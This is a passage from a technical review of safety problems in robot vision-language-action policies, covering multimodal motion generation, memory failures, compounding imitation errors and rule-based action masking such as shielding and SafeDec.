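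Using the checker's results to change what the planner generates next helps. If a plan's first move hits the glass, the planner can discard every plan that begins with that move. When each round multiplies the share of valid plans by a constant factor, the number of rounds needed grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the share doubled each round, the 200-choice task would go from 0.03% valid to nearly all valid in about 12 rounds. If the share grows only as a fixed power of the number of rounds, the number needed still grows exponentially with the length of the task.

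Checking the 200 choices in ten stages of 20 also works. It takes at most 80 candidates, with about a 9% chance that some stage uses up its candidates without finding a valid one. This assumes that each accepted stage leaves the robot able to finish, and that the robot can stop safely if a stage fails.

*CS-Pi* (2026) reports a simulated test in which a seven-joint arm had to reach a goal position without touching a set of spheres. The flow policy on its own scored 8.9% with 10 spheres and 0.8% with 16, although its training data included both layouts. Sampling candidates and discarding those that failed a check raised the scores to 56.7% and 14.1%, but required 388 to 492 network evaluations. The results show that an unconstrained generator can perform poorly in clutter, but they don't isolate the seam as the cause of the collisions.

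### Whether the assumptions hold

Soh and Lim state their main results for a policy that knows everything relevant about the scene. A real policy can also misjudge where the glass is, so this assumption doesn't inflate the estimate of invalid motions.

The assumption that the safe actions are disconnected is much more questionable. On an open counter, the arm can rise over the glass or stop short of it. If those motions count as valid, the left path can change gradually into the right path without touching the glass, and the theorem no longer implies a collision. Soh and Lim accept that the safe set is often connected when actions are small, but argue that the valid actions are disconnected again once each must also make progress, and that longer chunks widen the gap. But then an invalid motion between the two paths may be a harmless halt in front of the glass. Even a connected safe set doesn't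 guarantee safety, though, because the policy may still generate unsafe motions between the two paths.

It is also unclear how often policies face two modes. Datres and colleagues estimated how many distinct modes the demonstrations contain for nearly identical observations. Five standard simulated benchmarks averaged between 1.00 and 1.23 modes, while their own tissue-grasping data averaged 2.27 over 30 actions. Pan and colleagues also found no separate clusters of actions on three benchmarks, even in states chosen for their ambiguity. Replacing the random noise with zeros barely changed the success rate, which fell from 80% to 78% on the hardest of the three. If the paths around a glass were perfectly symmetrical, using zero noise would be dangerous because it favours neither side.

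Pan and colleagues suggest that demonstrations are too sparse for two conflicting actions to share nearly the same observation, so the policy chooses left or right based on small differences in what it observes. The problem may still occur between those observations, since a policy that is continuous in its camera input would have to pass through intermediate motions as the scene gradually changes. Neither study shows how common multiple modes are in the large, varied datasets behind current VLAs.

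The flow and diffusion generators described here are continuous. So are diffusion policies that draw fresh noise at every update, if all the draws are treated as one larger input. Continuity doesn't hold for a policy that samples discrete tokens, which can jump from left to right. Continuity alone doesn't determine the size of the seam, which in practice depends on how steep trained policies are.

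Datres and colleagues measured this on four simulated navigation tasks. On two of them, the map was steep between routes, invalid motions there were negligible, and the policy succeeded in 99–100% of runs. On the other two, the map was much less steep, 46% and 55% of the noise between routes led to invalid motions, and the policy succeeded in only 47% and 41% of runs. This fits the theory, but the two tasks with low success had 16 routes instead of two or four, so they may have been harder for other reasons.

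### Choosing the mode first

Soh and Lim's main remedy for the seam is to make the choice between left and right discrete. The policy picks a mode, and a continuous generator then produces the motion.

Lei and colleagues built a policy of this kind. A network first sorts the demonstrated chunks into 64 prototypes. At run time, a small classifier picks the most likely prototype for the current observation, and a flow model generates a correction to it in one pass. Across 18 simulated tasks, the policy succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 51% for the best earlier methods. Success fell to 56% without the classifier and to 1% without the correction. It was 61% with eight prototypes and 58% with 1,024. On four real-robot tasks, success averaged 78%, compared with 65% for a diffusion policy.

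These figures measure task success, not collisions. The classifier always takes its top choice, so some of the gain may come from committing to one mode rather than from covering several safely. The prototypes also group motions that look alike, even if there is an obstacle between them. If one prototype includes paths on both sides of a narrow glass, the policy can still generate a path between them that hits the glass.

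Giving the generator a label for the requested mode can fail, because the label may not affect the network's output. In two of Ma and colleagues' three real-robot tasks, a flow policy with such a label never carried out one of the two requested modes. Their method, MOSS, gives each mode its own distribution of starting noise and moves the distributions apart where the demonstrations diverge. On the real robot, MOSS followed the requested mode 84% of the time and had a success rate of 85%, compared with 41% and 73% for the labelled policy. The distributions still have overlapping tails and the map between them is still continuous, so some noise still produces motions between the modes, but the policy should draw it less often.

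MOSS needs a fixed list of modes before training, and a person or a program has to choose among them at run time. Soh and Lim note that a discrete choice makes the planner responsible for avoiding invalid behaviour. If the planner picks "left" while a hand is on the left, a generator that follows the instruction will move towards the hand.

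## What happens when a policy loses track of the task

The right choice between two motions can depend on what the robot has already done, which the current camera image may not show. For example, a hot plate can look the same whether or not the arm has pressed the switch.

### When the current image is not enough

According to *NativeMEM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the difficulty is that two histories can end in the same images, joint readings and instruction but call for different actions. A policy without memory responds to both in the same way, so it can't always choose the right action in both cases.

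Suppose the arm rests in the same position twice in every demonstration, once before pressing the plate's button and once before reaching for the mug, and the images at those two moments are identical. A memoryless policy that fits these demonstrations perfectly is equally likely to press the button or reach for the mug, so in half of its runs it never presses the button. If the same button turns the plate on and off, the policy also presses twice in some runs and turns the heat back on. The plate is off when the arm takes the mug only if the policy has pressed the button an odd number of times, which happens in 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 of runs.

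More demonstrations wouldn't help, because they would contain the same even split. *Remember what you did?* (2026), which adds a compressed memory of past actions to a policy, also attributes the failures of single-frame policies to limited observations rather than a shortage of data. The team that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of long household tasks, met the same ambiguity. Its paper, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), notes that a robot holding a radio looks identical at the start and end of the task.

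Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-Remember*, give a definition. A task's memory length is the shortest stretch of history that is enough to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour:

l_mem = smallest k such that π_demo(aₜ | all history, oₜ) = π_demo(aₜ | last k steps, oₜ) at every step t

A policy's context length, l_ctx, is the number of past steps it receives. The policy has a memory problem if l_mem > l_ctx. If the arm presses the switch 12 seconds before it reaches for the mug, at 50 commands a second, l_mem is about 600. For most VLAs, l_ctx is zero. The definition takes the demonstrator as the standard, so if the demonstrators never accounted for a hazard that had left the camera's view, a policy that also ignores it has no memory problem in this sense, even if it is unsafe.

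A policy can also receive the history and not use it, or use it and still misjudge which stage of the task it has reached. In the kitchen, a policy that lacks the history could move the arm into a wine glass that is no longer in view. A policy that doesn't use the history could leave the hot plate on even though it received images of the switch. A policy that misjudges the stage could pour a second time into a full mug.

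### History the policy never receives

*Spatial Memory for Out-of-Vision Manipulation in Vision-Language-Action* (2026) points out that VLAs usually assume the object named in the instruction is visible, and that models' estimates of an object's location get much worse once it is entirely out of view. It proposes a lasting map of the scene that the robot fills in as it looks around. Obstacles are harder than targets because instructions don't usually name them. An instruction about a mug won't mention a glass that is in the way. Safety-CHORES, a simulated benchmark, includes collisions with obstacles in the robot's blind spots.

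To estimate how often missing history causes failure, *HELM* (2026) ran OpenVLA on 200 long simulated tasks, and two annotators labelled the 83 failed runs. They attributed 41% of the failures to memory, meaning that the robot's action conflicted with a step it had completed before its history window began. Lengthening the window only partly solved the problem. With 64 past steps, success reached 65.1%, 16.4 points below the full HELM system.

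### History the policy receives and does not use

Liao and Cao (2026) tested whether a past image changes the action at all in *Present but Not Remembered*. They used three small open models that already receive past images: two versions of Octo, with 27 and 93 million parameters, and CronusVLA, with about 500 million. Octo receives the previous image and the current one. They took 250 pairs of images from recorded robot tasks and examined the actions the models proposed, without moving a robot.

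Their main test changes the past and leaves the present alone. A transformer processes its input in layers. At a chosen layer ℓ, the software overwrites the model's internal representation of the previous image with one from a different recording, and measures how far the action moves:

C_ℓ = ‖a_swapped − a_original‖ − C_null

Octo generates actions from random noise, so its actions vary slightly each time, even when the software swaps in the model's own representation. C_null is the change measured in that case. Liao and Cao ran the test with a clear current image and again with that image blacked out. If a model can fall back on past information, C should be higher when the current image is blacked out.

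In the smaller Octo, C at layer 4 rose from 0.087 to 0.141. By layer 6 it was about 0.04 in both conditions, and at the last layer it was zero. Blurring the current image or hiding part of it produced no significant rise. In a separate test, blocking the action output from drawing on the previous image also had a much smaller effect at layer 6. Liao and Cao conclude that Octo uses the past only as a fallback when it has lost almost all of the current image. That is a little too strong, because at the first layer the swap changed the action by 0.356 even with a clear view, compared with 0.481 in the dark.

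The bigger limitation seems to be how little the models store about the past. A simple statistical probe could recover part of the previous image from Octo's internal representation, with an R² of 0.39. But when the researchers first removed everything the current image already predicted, the probe explained at most 2% of what was left. CronusVLA stored equally little, although its reliance on the past fell when the current image went black. This is probably because demonstrators' actions seldom depend on anything outside the current image, so training doesn't push the models to store anything else. Only 3 of the 250 pairs contained a natural occlusion.

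These models are much smaller than OpenVLA, which has seven billion parameters, and their two-image window is too short to include a switch press from ten seconds earlier. So the study doesn't show whether larger policies ignore long histories.

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, tested whether memory leads to the right action in policies with longer memories. In one task, a simulated robot takes a block from one of two trays and later has to return it to the same tray, when both are empty. They built pairs of histories, one for each tray, that end in the same current input, and ran a policy called Mem-0 on both with the same random seed. Changing the history changed the action in every pair. But the policy chose the correct tray for both histories and every seed in only 20 of 64 pairs, although it had completed the task in all 20 of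 its ordinary qualifying runs. On a real two-armed robot, five of the nine completed manipulations ended at the wrong target.

If a kitchen robot behaved like this, its memory of pressing the button might change the path of its arm but not whether it presses it again.

### Copying the last action

A longer history can also make a policy worse. Robot actions change slowly, so the previous action predicts the next one very well. Suppose a demonstrator pours from a kettle at a steady tilt for three seconds, with 50 commands recorded each second. A policy that repeats its last action matches every command in the recording except the two that start and stop the pour. Its imitation loss is very low, but on the robot it would keep pouring after the mug was full.

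*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes the problem as unsolved and gives a driving example, in which a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. The 2026 paper also proves that a related fault can arise when a network learns from an operator's corrections. The network receives the base policy's action as an input and must predict the operator's action minus that action, so the input is part of the target.

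In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026), policies that received 24 earlier steps fitted the demonstrations better than policies without them, but could perform worse. One possible explanation is that they copied their past actions. Another is that a longer input gives the robot more ways to encounter something absent from its training. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found instead that the actions of modern diffusion policies depended less on previous actions than the demonstrators' did. It therefore trains the policy to predict past actions along with future ones. Designers who worry more about copying keep past actions out of the policy's memory. *μVLA* (2026), for example, uses an attention mask to stop information about actions from leaking into it.

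### Mistaking waiting for progress

A policy can use its history and still lose track of how much of the task it has done. Zhang and An (2026), in *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, studied a VLA whose memory holds 32 images spread evenly over the run, each stamped with its time. In one simulated task, the robot has to pick up and place a cube a given number of times and then press a button. It succeeded in 47 of 50 runs. When the researchers made it pause twice for five seconds, with nothing else changed, it succeeded in 16 of 50. In nearly all the failures, the robot pressed the button too early, as if it had done some of the work while standing still. Of the runs with pauses, 34 required two or more repetitions, and none of those succeeded.

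The researchers then repeated the pauses but kept those images out of the memory, and success returned to within three runs of the original level. So the memory caused the failure, not the interruption. When they left the robot undisturbed but multiplied the time stamps by 1.5, success fell to 18 runs, and every failure was an early press. Halving the stamps made the robot do extra repetitions. The policy had evidently learned to infer progress from elapsed time, which works well in demonstrations because they proceed at a steady pace. In this task, elapsed time alone gives the right count in 89% of cases.

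A policy trained without time stamps still succeeded in only 21 of 50 runs with pauses, because images from the pause took up places in its memory. Adding pauses to the training data didn't solve the problem either, and made counting worse. Another fix was to store events instead of evenly spaced images, by collapsing any stretch that ends in the same state as it began. This recovered at least half of the lost success without retraining.

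The result matters because robots often pause for safety reasons. If a monitor stops the arm while someone's hand is near the stove, a policy with this kind of memory may resume as though it had already switched off the plate. Zhang and An measured task success, not harm, but the early button presses show the robot skipping required steps.

Other long tasks produce similar errors. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) shows a VLA picking up two candles before opening the cabinet they belong in. In *TaskAnchor* (2026), a robot has to lift a block three times and then stop, but the baseline policy doesn't stop reliably. The images alone can't show whether the policy lost count or the robot had trouble gripping the block.

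One possible remedy is to tell the policy its current stage, using a division of the task similar to the one behind stage-aware rewards. *An Empirical Study on Stage-Information Interfaces for VLA Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that under direct training, neither a written stage name nor a stage number raised average success above that of the ordinary policy. The stage number did help in all three paired runs when introduced during continued training. A separate module has to supply the stage, and if it wrongly reports that the plate is off, the policy receives a false history.

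### How small errors grow

Even a policy with all the history it needs makes small mistakes, and over a long task they can add up to more than their number suggests. A mistake takes the robot to a state that the demonstrations may not cover, where it is more likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the classic bound. Let the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1, let T be the number of steps, and let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in states the expert visits. Then

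cost(π) ≤ cost(expert) + T²ε

With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, the policy makes an expected 0.2 mistakes per run while it stays on the expert's path. In the worst case, one mistake spoils every remaining step, up to 200 of them, so the bound is 0.2 × 200 = 40 spoiled steps. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the bound would be Tε = 0.2. In some problems the number of spoiled steps does grow with T², but in many tasks it grows more slowly.

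The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The robot runs its current policy, an expert labels the states it reaches with the action they would have taken, and training repeats on all the data collected so far. The policy thus learns what to do after its own mistakes. If ε is now the error rate in states that the policy itself visits, then

cost(π) ≤ cost(expert) + uTε

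where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can put things right within a step, u is about 1 and the bound is 0.2. If recovery takes five steps, it is about 1. But no expert can mend a broken wine glass. If every step after the breakage counts as a cost, u can approach T, and the bound returns to 40. Correction on the policy's own states therefore helps most with the mistakes that matter least for safety.

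It also can't supply missing history. If the images before and after pressing the switch are identical, the expert will label the same image "press" in one run and "reach" in another, and a memoryless policy will still have to guess.

The bound assumes that an action either matches the expert's or doesn't. That suits token policies, although the bound can be pessimistic even for them. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that with the usual logarithmic loss, the penalty for long tasks can disappear. A continuous command almost never matches the expert's exactly, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic policy that responds only to the current state can have errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when disturbances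 would die out on their own. For illustration, an error that grew by 5% a step would be about 17,000 times larger after 200 steps, turning a thousandth of a millimetre into 1.7 centimetres.

That proof does not always apply to diffusion policies, action chunking, or policies trained on sufficiently varied demonstrations. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested policies on 90 simulated tasks and found that a policy could match the success of chunking by choosing each action from an observation several steps old. But acting on old observations also delays the robot's response to a hand entering its path.

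Another option is to have the learned policy control less of the task. *SkipVLA* (2026) uses a conventional planner to bring the gripper to a familiar position above each object and calls the VLA only for the manipulation. If the VLA controlled two segments of 25 steps instead of all 200 steps, the T²ε bound would fall from 40 to 2 × 25² × 0.001 = 1.25, provided that the planner undoes earlier errors. SkipVLA currently handles only pick-and-place tasks.

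### Compressing, selecting and writing down the past

Several methods from 2026 give the policy a memory small enough to be practical. NativeMEM compresses each past image from each camera into a single token, so a minute of history from two cameras, at two images a second, takes 240 tokens. In the first of two training stages, the VLA stays frozen while a copy of its image encoder learns to produce tokens that help the VLA predict the demonstrator's actions. The copy is then frozen while the VLA learns the task. Wang and colleagues could adapt an ordinary VLA to use this memory on a new task with 100 demonstrations and about five hours of training.

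Divide-and-Remember keeps a fixed number of pieces of past images, usually K = 64 tokens, and learns which ones to keep. It aims to maximise I(aₜ; mₜ | oₜ), the information that the memory mₜ provides about the next action beyond what the current image already gives. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take a pool of tokens from past images, in order of time. If there are no more than K, keep them all.
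2. Otherwise split the pool in two. The earlier part gets the largest number of tokens that is K, 2K, 4K and so on but still smaller than the whole pool.
3. Apply the same procedure to each part, which leaves at most K tokens from each.
4. Join the survivors. A small network scores these tokens, at most 2K of them, and keeps the best K.
5. Give the final K tokens to the policy together with the current image.

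With a pool of 512 tokens, the procedure starts with eight groups of 64 and runs the same small network seven times. The network is trained only through the policy's imitation loss, so it learns to keep tokens that help predict the demonstrator's next action. Yu and colleagues exclude past actions to prevent copying. A token showing a glass that the demonstrators steered around has a good chance of being kept, but one showing a glass that never affected their movements may be discarded, and a discarded token can't come back later in the same selection. The pool is drawn from evenly spaced images, so a long pause would take up space here too.

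*HeLM* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to HELM, uses a written log. After every action chunk, a vision-language model acting as a planner looks at the scene and decides whether an event from a fixed list has occurred, such as "pressed red button". If so, it updates the log and gives the VLA its next command. On LIBERO-Mem, a simulated test of memory, this raised the success rate from 36.5% to 58.5%. Adding the same kind of planner without a log lowered it to 12.0%, so the gain came from the memory and not merely from having a planner.

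The table gives the main results. The tasks differ from row to row, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Method | What the robot keeps | Success | Best rival memory | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NativeMEM, 5 simulated tasks | One token per past image | 84.0% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Divide-and-Remember, 16 simulated tasks | 64 selected image tokens | 38.6% | 32.2% | 17.9% |
| HeLM, 5 real-robot tasks | A written log | 81.3% | 29.3% | 0% |

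Divide-and-Remember did better on a real robot, succeeding in 35 of 40 trials, compared with 3 without memory. In simulation it still failed most of the time, partly because some tasks require precision that memory can't provide. Raising its budget to 256 tokens brought success to 50.1%. When the robot had to act at a particular moment, Divide-and-Remember did worse than a rival that compresses the whole history.

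A person or a program can read HeLM's log, and could stop the arm from lifting the mug until the log records that the plate is off. But the log can be wrong. Detection errors caused 64.1% of HeLM's failures, and most of these errors were false alarms, in which the model recorded an event that hadn't happened. HeLM can't correct false entries itself. If the finger slipped off the switch but the log recorded a successful press, the robot would go on to the mug, and would appear to have better grounds for doing so than a robot with no memory. HeLM can also miss an event that begins and ends within one chunk.

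A true record can also go out of date, for example if somebody turns the plate back on. In *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), a Spot robot dog searched for objects using stored observations. A baseline method chose its destination from an outdated memory in all three test situations. After repeated failures to find the object, the proposed method keeps the record but stops using it to direct the robot.

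### Which studies measure safety

NativeMEM, Divide-and-Remember and HeLM all report task success, but none counts collisions, spills or burns. HeLM's 81.3% success rate comes closest to a safety measure, because a run counts only if the robot completes every step in the right order and then stops. But its tasks involve buttons, drawers and wiping a window, so a step out of order does no damage. Kim and colleagues' survey accepts reliability as evidence of safety only when a study links it to reduced hazards.

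A few tests do link memory to safety. *SPOC* (2026) includes tasks in which a household robot must turn off appliances within a set number of steps to prevent a fire or a flood, with five test cases for each of five hazards. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) keeps a running estimate of each object's state so that the robot can anticipate danger. Both concern planners that choose among ready-made skills, so they don't show whether a better memory would make a VLA safer.

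*SayDo* (2026) tests general-purpose models on eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks with harmless instructions and hidden hazards. In one, the robot spills a laboratory culture during an earlier task and then receives a new instruction. The safe response is to stop and tell a person, which requires the model to connect the new instruction with the spill it caused.

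## Blocking unsafe action tokens during generation

Token masking can stop an unsafe proposal before the policy makes it, but the software needs a way to decide which actions to remove.

### Shielding

The idea is older than VLAs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) attached a small program called a shield to a reinforcement learning agent. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the agent's chosen action only if it is unsafe. The second method also works with a policy that has finished training. If the policy ranks its actions, the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one.

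A shield has to account for more than the next step. In one example, a controller opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank. With the valve open, up to two litres a second flow in, and possibly nothing flows out. The tank must not overflow, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. If the controller opens the valve at 94 litres, the tank may hold 96 litres a second later, which breaks no rule. After another second it may hold 98. Leaving the valve open may then fill the tank, and closing it would break the three-second rule. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

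To find such limits in advance, Alshiekh and colleagues treat control as a game against the environment, which may do anything that a rough model of it allows. An algorithm computes the winning region W, the set of states from which the controller can keep to the rule whatever the environment does. The shield then permits the actions

{ a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

where g is the current state of the game, l is the latest observation and δ gives the next state. Every state in W has at least one action that leads to another state in W, so the shield never runs out of permitted actions. It also forbids no more than it must, since each forbidden action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

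The proof assumes that the model covers everything the real environment can do. Building such a model is feasible for the tank, whose game has only 602 states, but much harder for a kitchen full of movable objects.

### Scoring a rule

Alshiekh and colleagues wrote their rules in linear temporal logic, in which a run either obeys a rule or breaks it. Signal temporal logic (STL) also measures by how much. In STL, "always stay out of this region" becomes

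φ = G ( d(x) > 0 )

where x is the robot's position and d(x) is its distance from the edge of the region, counted as negative inside. G stands for "globally", meaning at every moment. The score of a run, called its robustness, is the smallest margin at any time:

ρ(φ) = minₜ d(xₜ)

If a robot is 50, 30 and then 10 cm from the region at successive steps, ρ is 0.1 metres. If the next step takes it 4 cm inside, ρ drops to −0.04 metres, and no later step can raise it.

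Longer rules combine these scores. "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores, "A or B" takes the higher, and "not A" reverses the sign. "Eventually A" takes the highest score that A reaches within the time limit. An "until" operator suits rules about order, such as keeping the mug where it is until the hot plate is off. A rule may compare a distance in metres with a temperature in degrees, so whoever writes it has to put the two on a common scale.

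### SafeDec

Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues (2025), in *SafeDec*, use STL rules to restrict policies that generate action tokens. Their work appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The policies drive a mobile robot around a house, and each token stands for a whole action, such as moving forward 20 cm or turning 30 degrees. At every step, SafeDec works as follows:

1. The policy gives each action i a score zᵢ. Without SafeDec, the robot would take action i with probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).
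2. A simple motion model, which treats the robot as a unicycle, predicts the state x̂ᵢ that each action would lead to.
3. The software adds x̂ᵢ to the record of the run so far and computes the robustness rᵢ of the result.
4. It adjusts the scores, recomputes the probabilities and draws an action.

The hard version removes every action that would break the rule:

z̃ᵢ = −∞ if the run including x̂ᵢ breaks the rule, and z̃ᵢ = zᵢ otherwise

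The soft version adds a bonus that grows with robustness:

z̃ᵢ = zᵢ + β · exp(α rᵢ)

Here β sets the size of the bonus and α sets how sharply it depends on robustness. Suppose a policy prefers an action that would take the robot 10 cm into a forbidden region, and that α = 5 and β = 1:

| Action | Score z | Robustness r | Original | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 2 | −0.1 | 67% | 0% | 23% |
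| Left | 1 | 0.2 | 24% | 73% | 69% |
| Right | 0 | 0.1 | 9% | 27% | 9% |

The soft version raises all three scores, but it raises those of the safe actions more than that of the violating one. The 23% chance of a violation is still large, since a robot facing three such choices in a row would break the rule at least once 54% of the time.

Kapoor and colleagues defend the soft version because the motion model is imperfect. An action that appears to clip the edge of the region may miss it, and the hard version would rule that action out completely. However, the bonus has little effect once the robot is well inside the region. If every action leads to a state a metre inside, each bonus is about 0.007 and the policy acts almost as though there were no rule. Also, because an "always" rule keeps the lowest margin so far in the run, the formula as written gives the same bonus to every action that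 doesn't set a new low. After the robot has entered the region once, the soft version therefore doesn't steer it back out, and the hard version blocks every action.

### Results on three navigation policies

Kapoor and colleagues tested SafeDec in simulated homes on three policies: SPOC (unrelated to the planning benchmark of the same name), FLaRe and PoliFormer. They placed forbidden regions at random and gave the robot instructions such as "find the sofa". For comparison, they also tested a simple filter that lets the policy choose, then substitutes a preset action, such as turning in place, if the choice would break the rule. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that obeyed the avoidance rule, then the percentage that completed the task, over 200 runs:

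| Policy | Unconstrained | Simple filter | SafeDec, hard | SafeDec, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 72.0 / 82.5 | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 72.5 | 93.0 / 76.0 |
| FLaRe | 75.5 / 82.0 | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 81.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 |
| PoliFormer | 77.0 / 82.5 | 100 / 75.5 | 100 / 78.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |

For SPOC, the advantage of SafeDec's hard version over the filter is one extra success in 200 runs, but it is larger elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues also tested rules about staying within permitted areas, visiting one region before another, and never returning to a region after leaving it. Across the twelve combinations of policy and rule, the hard version's success rate was between 0.5 and 5 points higher than the filter's, with an average difference of 2.8. Sampling error could explain any one of these differences, but all twelve favour the hard version, so the gain is probably real. A plausible explanation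 is that the policy's second choice is usually more useful than turning in place. But the filter is just as safe, so the safety comes from checking predicted states against the rule, and masking the scores adds only some task success.

SPOC's success rate is ten points lower with the hard version, but the unconstrained policy's rate includes runs that broke the rule. The unconstrained policy obeyed the rule in 72.0% of runs, so at most 72.0% were both safe and successful. With the hard version, every run was safe, so 72.5% were both. The same holds for the other two policies on this rule. The soft version completes more tasks, but it broke the rule in 4% to 20% of runs across all twelve combinations.

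SafeDec can also restrict a policy that has already had safety training. SafeVLA, which was trained with explicit penalties for harm, had a mean safety cost of 0.205 on rules about fragile and dangerous objects from the Safety-CHORES benchmark. Adding SafeDec's hard version cut this to 0.015, while task success fell from 86.5% to 82.0%. The soft version cut it to 0.060 with almost no loss of success. With FLaRe, which had no such training, the hard version only reduced the cost from 0.192 to 0.115. Even with the hard version, the cost stayed above zero, so restricting the policies to actions that SafeDec predicted would obey the STL rules did not prevent every violation the benchmark counts.

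Kim and colleagues point out that such a guarantee holds only relative to the encoded rule and the interface. SafeDec needs the locations of the robot and the forbidden regions, as well as a correct motion model. When Kapoor and colleagues added random errors of about 1 cm and 1 degree per step to the motion, rule satisfaction fell slightly. The regions were fixed coordinates in a simulator, so the tests don't show how well SafeDec would protect a wine glass that the robot has to locate with a camera. Evaluating the rule takes only about ten microseconds per step, so unlike the LEASH checks, it adds almost no delay.

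### Permitted steps that lead nowhere

In SafeDec's tests, each action is a single token, but OpenVLA needs seven tokens for one command, and the first few don't fully determine where the gripper will go. If the last token only opens or closes the gripper, the first six may already have committed the arm to hitting a glass. Software that masks one token at a time must then either allow the collision or discard the command.

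The underlying problem is that masking each step differs from conditioning on the whole sequence. Conditioning keeps only the sequences that obey the rule and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a text example. A model writes five binary digits at random, and the rule is that a string starting with 0 must contain only zeros. The seventeen valid strings are 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. All are equally likely before the rule is applied, so conditioning would give each a probability of 1/17. But masking removes a digit only if no valid string could follow it. Both 0 and 1 are valid first digits, so the model still starts with 0 half the time and must then write only zeros, which gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

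*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the correction:

p(v | y, rule obeyed) = p(v | y) · h(yv) / h(y)

Here y is the sequence so far, v is a possible next token, and h is the probability that the model would then produce a valid sequence with no tokens blocked. In the example, h is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which gives the first digit the correct odds of 1 to 16.

Suppose a robot's policy chooses a narrow passage 60% of the time and a wide hallway 40% of the time. Without intervention, it would obey the rule in 10% of runs through the passage and 90% of runs through the hallway. Both first steps are permitted, so masking leaves the split at 60 to 40. Conditioning on obeying the rule changes the split to 14 to 86, since 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and 0.06 is about 14% of their sum. Kapoor and colleagues state this conditioned distribution as their ideal, but checking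 only the next state can't produce it.

When h is zero, the step leads to a dead end. The mask may then have to remove every action a few steps later, as in the water tank. SafeDec kept its perfect record in the tests, probably because the robot could always turn in place without entering a new region. In another example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before its next predicted position is over the edge.

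Turning in place is safe but doesn't find the sofa. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, call an action a safe dead end if it passes the local safety check but leaves the policy no chance of completing the task safely. They derive the probability that each action should have if only safe, successful runs count. Without extra weights for reward and cost, it is

q(a) ∝ π(a) · Z(a)

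where π(a) is the policy's original probability and Z(a) is the probability that the same policy would finish the task safely after a. Z plays the same part as h, except that a run must also succeed. It depends on the policy, so Z(a) = 0 doesn't mean that a better controller would fail too.

Computing h or Z exactly would require adding up all possible futures. For text, Özgü and colleagues train a small network to estimate h from information that grammar-checking software already tracks. By a standard measure of divergence, their main versions came four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking, and they took at most 1.25 times as long. A robot's future is harder to estimate because it also depends on objects and people around it.

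Nguyen and colleagues therefore use an approximation called VICS-G. It takes the policy's action unless an alarm goes off, in which case it compares a few candidate actions by their original probability, their predicted safety margin and a rough estimate of whether the robot can still finish the task. In six Safety-CHORES settings, this lowered the mean safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the method with a run in which the robot had to find an apple. The original policy failed with a safety cost of 23, SafeDec's soft version ended early with a cost of 3 and left the task unfinished, and VICS-G reached the apple with a cost of 11. VICS-G does not guarantee that the robot avoids dead ends, because an action that leads to one may not set off the alarm.

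### Checking the rest of the run

A next-state check also can't enforce a deadline. If a robot must reach its charger within 60 steps, driving away from it breaks no rule until the time runs out. Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, handle such rules with a second policy, trained only to satisfy the STL rule. For each action a, the software simulates taking a and then following this backup policy until the rule's time limit. It sets J(a) = 1 if the simulated run obeys the rule and J(a) = 0 if it doesn't. It then looks for the action probabilities π closest to the original ones, π₀:

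minimise Σₐ π(a) log [ π(a) / π₀(a) ]  subject to  Σₐ π(a) J(a) ≥ δ

The first sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The threshold δ sets how much probability must go to actions with J = 1. The solution has the form π₀(a) · exp(κ J(a)), rescaled to sum to one. This resembles the solution for reward training, in which no action's probability ever reaches zero. But Yüksel and Aksaray set δ = 1, which makes κ infinite and leaves

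π\*(a) = π₀(a) / Σ_{b ∈ S} π₀(b) if a is in S, and 0 otherwise

where S is the set of actions with J = 1. This is hard masking again. If only left and right had J = 1 in the earlier example, their probabilities would again be 73% and 27%. The improvement lies in the test that decides which actions to mask.

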